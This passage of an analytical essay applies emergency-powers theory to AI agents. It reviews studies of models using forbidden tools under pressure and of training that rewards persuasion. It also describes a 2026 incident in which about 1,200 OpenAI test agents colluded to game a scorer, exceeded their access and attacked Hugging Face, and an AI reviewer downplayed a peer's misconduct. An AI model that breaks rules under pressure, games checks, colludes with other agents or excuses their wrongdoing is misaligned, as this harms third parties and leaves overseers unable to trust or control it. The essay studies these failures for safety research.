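The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The table gives the results for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas, and also covers cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's.

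| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer for its own carelessness. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large enough, adding teams lowers the risk, since only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams makes a disaster less likely because losing matters less. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge, and making agreements to take more precautions than competition would produce.

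The percentages depend on the values assumed for μ and *e*, so they are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements, including levels of enmity that vary between teams, uncertain knowledge of capabilities, and a race that unfolds over time. Critics have questioned the assumption that precautions always slow a team down, since an unreliable system may be less useful and careful work could help a team win. Others have proposed adding a government regulator. A regulator with the power to stop unsafe projects would change the model more fundamentally than the other refinements, because it would add the veto that the teams lack.

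Drexler argues that having more actors makes collusion harder, but in the race model it usually makes a disaster more likely. Both can be right, because the critics in Drexler's proposal can stop a bad plan, while the racing teams can't stop anyone. The rivals in Madison's scheme need to know what the executive is doing to resist it, but in the model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities are never safer than teams that know nothing. Knowing more helps a rival who can block the other side, but it may frighten one who can only go faster. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would therefore need both detection and a credible means of disabling projects, since detection alone might make the race worse.

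A race can also weaken the checks inside each competitor. A company that fears losing can claim that it has no time for another review, and the claim stays plausible until the race ends. This resembles the open-ended emergency that worried Quirk in 2001. A checking agent owned by that company would face a claim of urgency, a reward for finishing and an owner who wants approval.

### Rossiter's criteria as rules for agents

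Software can enforce some of Rossiter's eleven criteria more reliably than a constitution can, because it can block an unauthorised action instead of leaving it to be condemned later. The table uses his numbering.

| What the criteria require | Could a rule enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Someone else begins and ends the emergency (2, 9) | Yes. Software can ignore an agent's own declaration. |
| The end is fixed at the start, nothing is permanent, and earlier conditions return (3, 6, 11) | Mostly. Permissions can expire automatically, but nobody can recall a leaked file. |
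| Actions stay within the law, and someone answers for them (4, 8) | Partly. Software can block forbidden actions and record the rest, but people must judge the record. |
| Every group that defends the existing order takes part (7) | Partly. A rule can require votes from agents with different owners, but it can't make them independent. |
| The emergency is necessary, the measures are proportionate, and they stop when it is over (1, 5, 10) | No. These require a judgement about the world. |

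Blockchain projects have already tried some of these rules. In November 2025, thieves exploited a flaw in the Balancer exchange. In some of its older pools of money, the power to pause trading had expired on schedule under a sunset clause, and the theft succeeded. In newer pools, the team still had that power and used it to contain the loss. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the program has passed certain security tests, and requiring committees to renew their mandates periodically.

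After the same theft, a seven-member committee at another project, StakeWise, destroyed tokens that the thief held and issued replacements, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to give up the power it had just used. Rossiter would have approved, but the restraint came from the people who held the power, as it did in Rome.

People may also trigger emergency powers when there is no emergency. MakerDAO, a lending project, built a mechanism that let its members shut down the whole system in an emergency. The mechanism was later withdrawn, and Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason such mechanisms are hard to maintain.

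Schmitt's question of who decides arises again for the criteria that software cannot enforce. Having a program declare an emergency whenever some measurement crosses a threshold would not avoid the question, because someone has to choose the threshold and someone else may be able to falsify the measurement. The threshold also cannot cover a danger that nobody thought to measure.

The Ethereum blockchain faced such a case in 2016. An attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program, to take money in a way the program's rules allowed. Most of the community adopted a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old one running as Ethereum Classic. Schmitt was right that the existing rules could not settle what to do, but thousands of people, rather than a single sovereign, settled it by each choosing which ledger to follow.

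The law is also unsettled on who may stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that no American law or rule written specifically for AI sets out an institutional process for stopping a system that is already running. Vietnam lets a state authority request the suspension of certain older systems once it determines that they risk causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. China's rules for human-like AI services divide the power to stop those services between the provider and the regulator.

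In Ruan and Zhang's system, software automatically freezes suspect work if people fail to act on a warning. Like Ackerman's escalator, this default ends the exceptional activity when people do nothing. But a freeze is not always safer. If the agent is managing a hospital's backup power, stopping it could kill patients, so the people who choose the default make part of the emergency decision in advance.

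## What AI agents and their developers have done under pressure

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of this argument by measuring whether single agents break rules under pressure, how training to win an audience changes a model, and how models behave in simulated crises. An incident in July 2026 then showed how about 1,200 agents treated one another when nobody had planned for them to meet.

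### Deadlines and forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a choice between two tools for the same task. One was safe. The instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the researchers told the model that the error came from the system behind the tool. The model could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

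The agent then received up to 12 messages that gradually increased the pressure. In the deadline version, the time left shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages went from automated notices to messages from board members. The pressure in five other versions came from lost revenue, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more authority, and hints that nobody was watching. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool at least once.

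| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of pressure. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first pressure message but up to 156 in a full run, so over a full run it had many more chances to break the rule and saw the safe tool fail many more times. For some models, more than 90 percent of the violations came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. A neutral reminder might have had some of the same effect, but the researchers did not test one.

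When the researchers asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time, so the agents did not lack information. They resemble the judge in the earlier example who knows that a measure is unnecessary and upholds it anyway. The models' most common justification was that they needed the forbidden tool to finish the task. Officials who exceed their powers usually plead necessity too, which is why Rossiter wanted someone else to judge whether a measure is necessary.

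GPT-4o gave up the task as impossible to do safely at about half of the pressure levels, more often than any other model, but it still used the forbidden tool in 46 percent of the scenarios. These results suggest that a single refusal is not a reliable safeguard, because a checker that refuses a request at first may approve it after being asked repeatedly.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and may do better, although Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its score. Each agent worked alone, so the experiment shows how an agent behaves when an exception would help it, but only suggests how another agent would respond to a request for one.

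### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied rewards instead of pressure. They had two small open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model further on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

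With either method, harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The relative increases sound alarming, but several start from a low base:

- One model's share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, an increase of 189 percent.
- The same model's share of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent with the simpler method.
- The other model's social media disinformation fell, from 7.8 to 5.5 percent with the second method.

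The models became somewhat less honest despite instructions to be truthful. The training also made them more persuasive to real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou tested what happens when approval is the only reward. Their design was only loosely competitive, because both versions came from the same model and no rival could expose a false claim. A checking agent that people reward for pleasing them could drift in the same way, but the experiment included no checkers.

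### Rivals in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, from options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored the warlike options up to 1,000. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

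GPT-5.2 changed most. Its median peak rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 17 percent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game but won three quarters of the games with a deadline, so the change was an improvement if only winning counts. Claude Sonnet 4's median stayed around 850 in both conditions, so the deadline mainly affected GPT-5.2.

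The deadlines in Payne's study came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, that may have provoked escalation by themselves. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadlines as the cause. With only 21 games and three models, the question is still open.

Two other results matter for agents meant to restrain one another. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Neither player could block the other, as was also true of the racing teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

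Second, good behaviour in calm conditions misled the opponents. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched the strike that defeated Gemini. An operator could make the same mistake by giving an agent more freedom because of its record in routine work. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 noted that "time pressure" might bias it towards "worst-case interpretations", but six turns later it still chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into full nuclear war.

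### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

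The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the account.

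According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. In their reasoning, they mentioned the value of the information to the group and an inclination to help their "peers".

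At least one agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. METR's day-by-day account includes no case of an agent warning a person. OpenAI had begun a security investigation on 5 July because the agents' earlier activity had caused an outage. Most of the attackers stopped together on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

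The share of agents that joined the attack does not show how many of OpenAI's agents would have attacked another company. METR's records cover only agents that used the message board, most of which had impossible tasks and so had a reason to look for a way to cheat. Some agents that stayed out of the attack may have been busy with something else rather than opposed to it.

#### Vetoes that protected the group

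The agents restrained one another, but for their own purposes. Within four days they had developed customs for managing shared tools. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Only the owner was allowed to write to it, so a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to replace it. The teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

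In a case with higher stakes, an agent told the group that it would go ahead with its plan unless someone vetoed it, waited about 40 seconds, and proceeded when nobody answered. Another agent obtained access to a cloud computing service, noted that the message board did not prohibit using it, and considered itself free to explore. Both agents treated silence as permission, much as German governments treated the Reichstag's silence under Article 48.

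The agents also tried to guard against forged orders. After one accidentally impersonated another, some adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader confirm that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent considered checking a signature but acted on the message without doing so. Registered identities made it easier here to coordinate an unauthorised project, whereas Brin hoped they would help AI systems hold one another to account.

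When agents objected to one another's plans, it was usually because a plan might fail or damage something they shared. One built a device to send the others information about the scorer after its own run had ended, then removed it because the risk to its own task was too high. The agents' veto customs gave them the means that Madison asked for but not the motive, because they shared a goal and none had a reason to defend Hugging Face.

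#### One model and one mistake

About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single research model. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and its summary of its own investigation describes the models as operating under "reduced safeguards".

The agents also shared a false belief. They worked out early how to produce the answers to their tasks, but did not simply submit them, because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had set up no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a safeguard that did not exist. Most of them got this belief from the same published paper about the test, and the message board repeated it to newcomers, so adding more agents did not correct the error.

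The incident doesn't show whether the near-unanimous attack happened because the agents shared a model. They also had the same kind of task and the same incentive, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which also joined, came from the same developer. Nobody ran the same test with agents from several companies.

### When a model reviews its peers

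METR's method was a small test of whether one AI system will excuse another. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them, even though some of the attackers ran on that model.

The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one record, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents were accomplices in the attack, so their approval did not authorise it.

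METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, though it is not confident that it would have noticed. The analysts also made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of data, so poor judgment could explain their leniency just as well as sympathy for a peer. Giving the same records to models from other developers and to human experts would help show which it was. Either way, the problem is similar for a company that plans to have one agent check another, because the reviewer had the evidence and was under no time pressure, yet still passed over the misconduct.

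### What the developers did

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to act. In May, agents were already using the company's software in unexpected ways to communicate, according to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report on the incident. METR reports that an agent gained administrator access to that software on 26 June. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

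OpenAI had most of the relevant information and the power to stop its own tests, and it stopped them for about two days. Whether competition hurried the restart is unknown, because METR had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the earlier problems.

Other decisions in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether a race makes developers less careful. In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The racing model predicts this behaviour, since a team can take more precautions when it is far ahead than when the contest is close.

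After the July incident, however, the leading developers slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which the company lifted on 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October.

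These pauses count against the simplest version of the racing argument, which holds that no developer can stop. They are weaker evidence that developers will restrain themselves when doing so requires a large sacrifice. Most lasted only weeks, and they followed embarrassing incidents that had made it harder to carry on, as the Abu Ghraib photographs did in 2004. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Under Rossiter's second and ninth criteria, those who hold emergency powers should not decide when those powers begin or end. Leaving such decisions to the company involved is no more reliable when the emergency measure is restraint.

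Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have recognised the limits of acting alone. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which it could do without its rivals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

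If outside evaluators were free to report what they found, they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises. But their reports would not give rivals the power to stop one another, and in the racing model information alone never made the teams safer.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies varied urgency while agents could block one another, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Sehwag and colleagues varied pressure but gave nobody a veto. Payne's players could not stop each other, and El and Zou's models had no opponents to stop. The Hugging Face agents had vetoes, but nobody controlled the conditions.

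A fairly simple design would fill the gap. One agent asks to override a safety rule, for example to exceed a limit on a power grid. A second agent can approve the request, block it or alert a person, and it can look up records that the first agent can't alter. The researchers would vary three things:

1. *Urgency.* In half of the cases the request comes with a deadline of minutes and a warning of disaster. In the other half there are days to decide. The records stay the same, and the researchers write each case so that the right answer does not depend on the deadline.
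2. *Lineage.* The two agents run either on the same model or on models from different developers. Every model takes both roles, so that a generally strict or careless model does not distort the comparison.
3. *Justification.* The records support half of the requests and contradict the other half.

The main measure is the rate of justified blocking, which is the share of unjustified requests that the second agent stops. Researchers would also have to report how often it blocks justified requests, because an agent that refuses everything would score 100 percent on the first measure.

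| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Justified blocking falls under urgency by the same amount for both kinds of pair | Urgency itself weakens the check. |
| It falls mainly when the agents share a model | The same alarming message misleads both agents. |
| It is lower for agents that share a model even when there is plenty of time | The agents favour or resemble each other regardless of any crisis, much as party loyalty works in Congress. |
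| It holds steady or rises under urgency, but the agents also block more justified requests | Urgency makes the checkers stricter without making them better judges. |

The experiment could be fairly small. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 300 unjustified requests in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in justified blocking from 80 to 70 percent. Testing whether the fall is ten points larger for agents that share a model would take nearly twice as many. The requests should be different cases rather than reruns of a few, but that is feasible, since Sehwag and colleagues wrote 979 scenarios for their benchmark.

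The Hugging Face incident suggests a fourth variation: whether the second agent gains anything if the request succeeds. The agents on the message board shared a model and a goal, and only an experiment that separates the two can show which one made them so willing to join. The experiment should also let some pairs work together for days before the urgent request arrives, because PropensityBench's agents faced pressure alone and within a single task, whereas many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already exchanged favours for a day or more.
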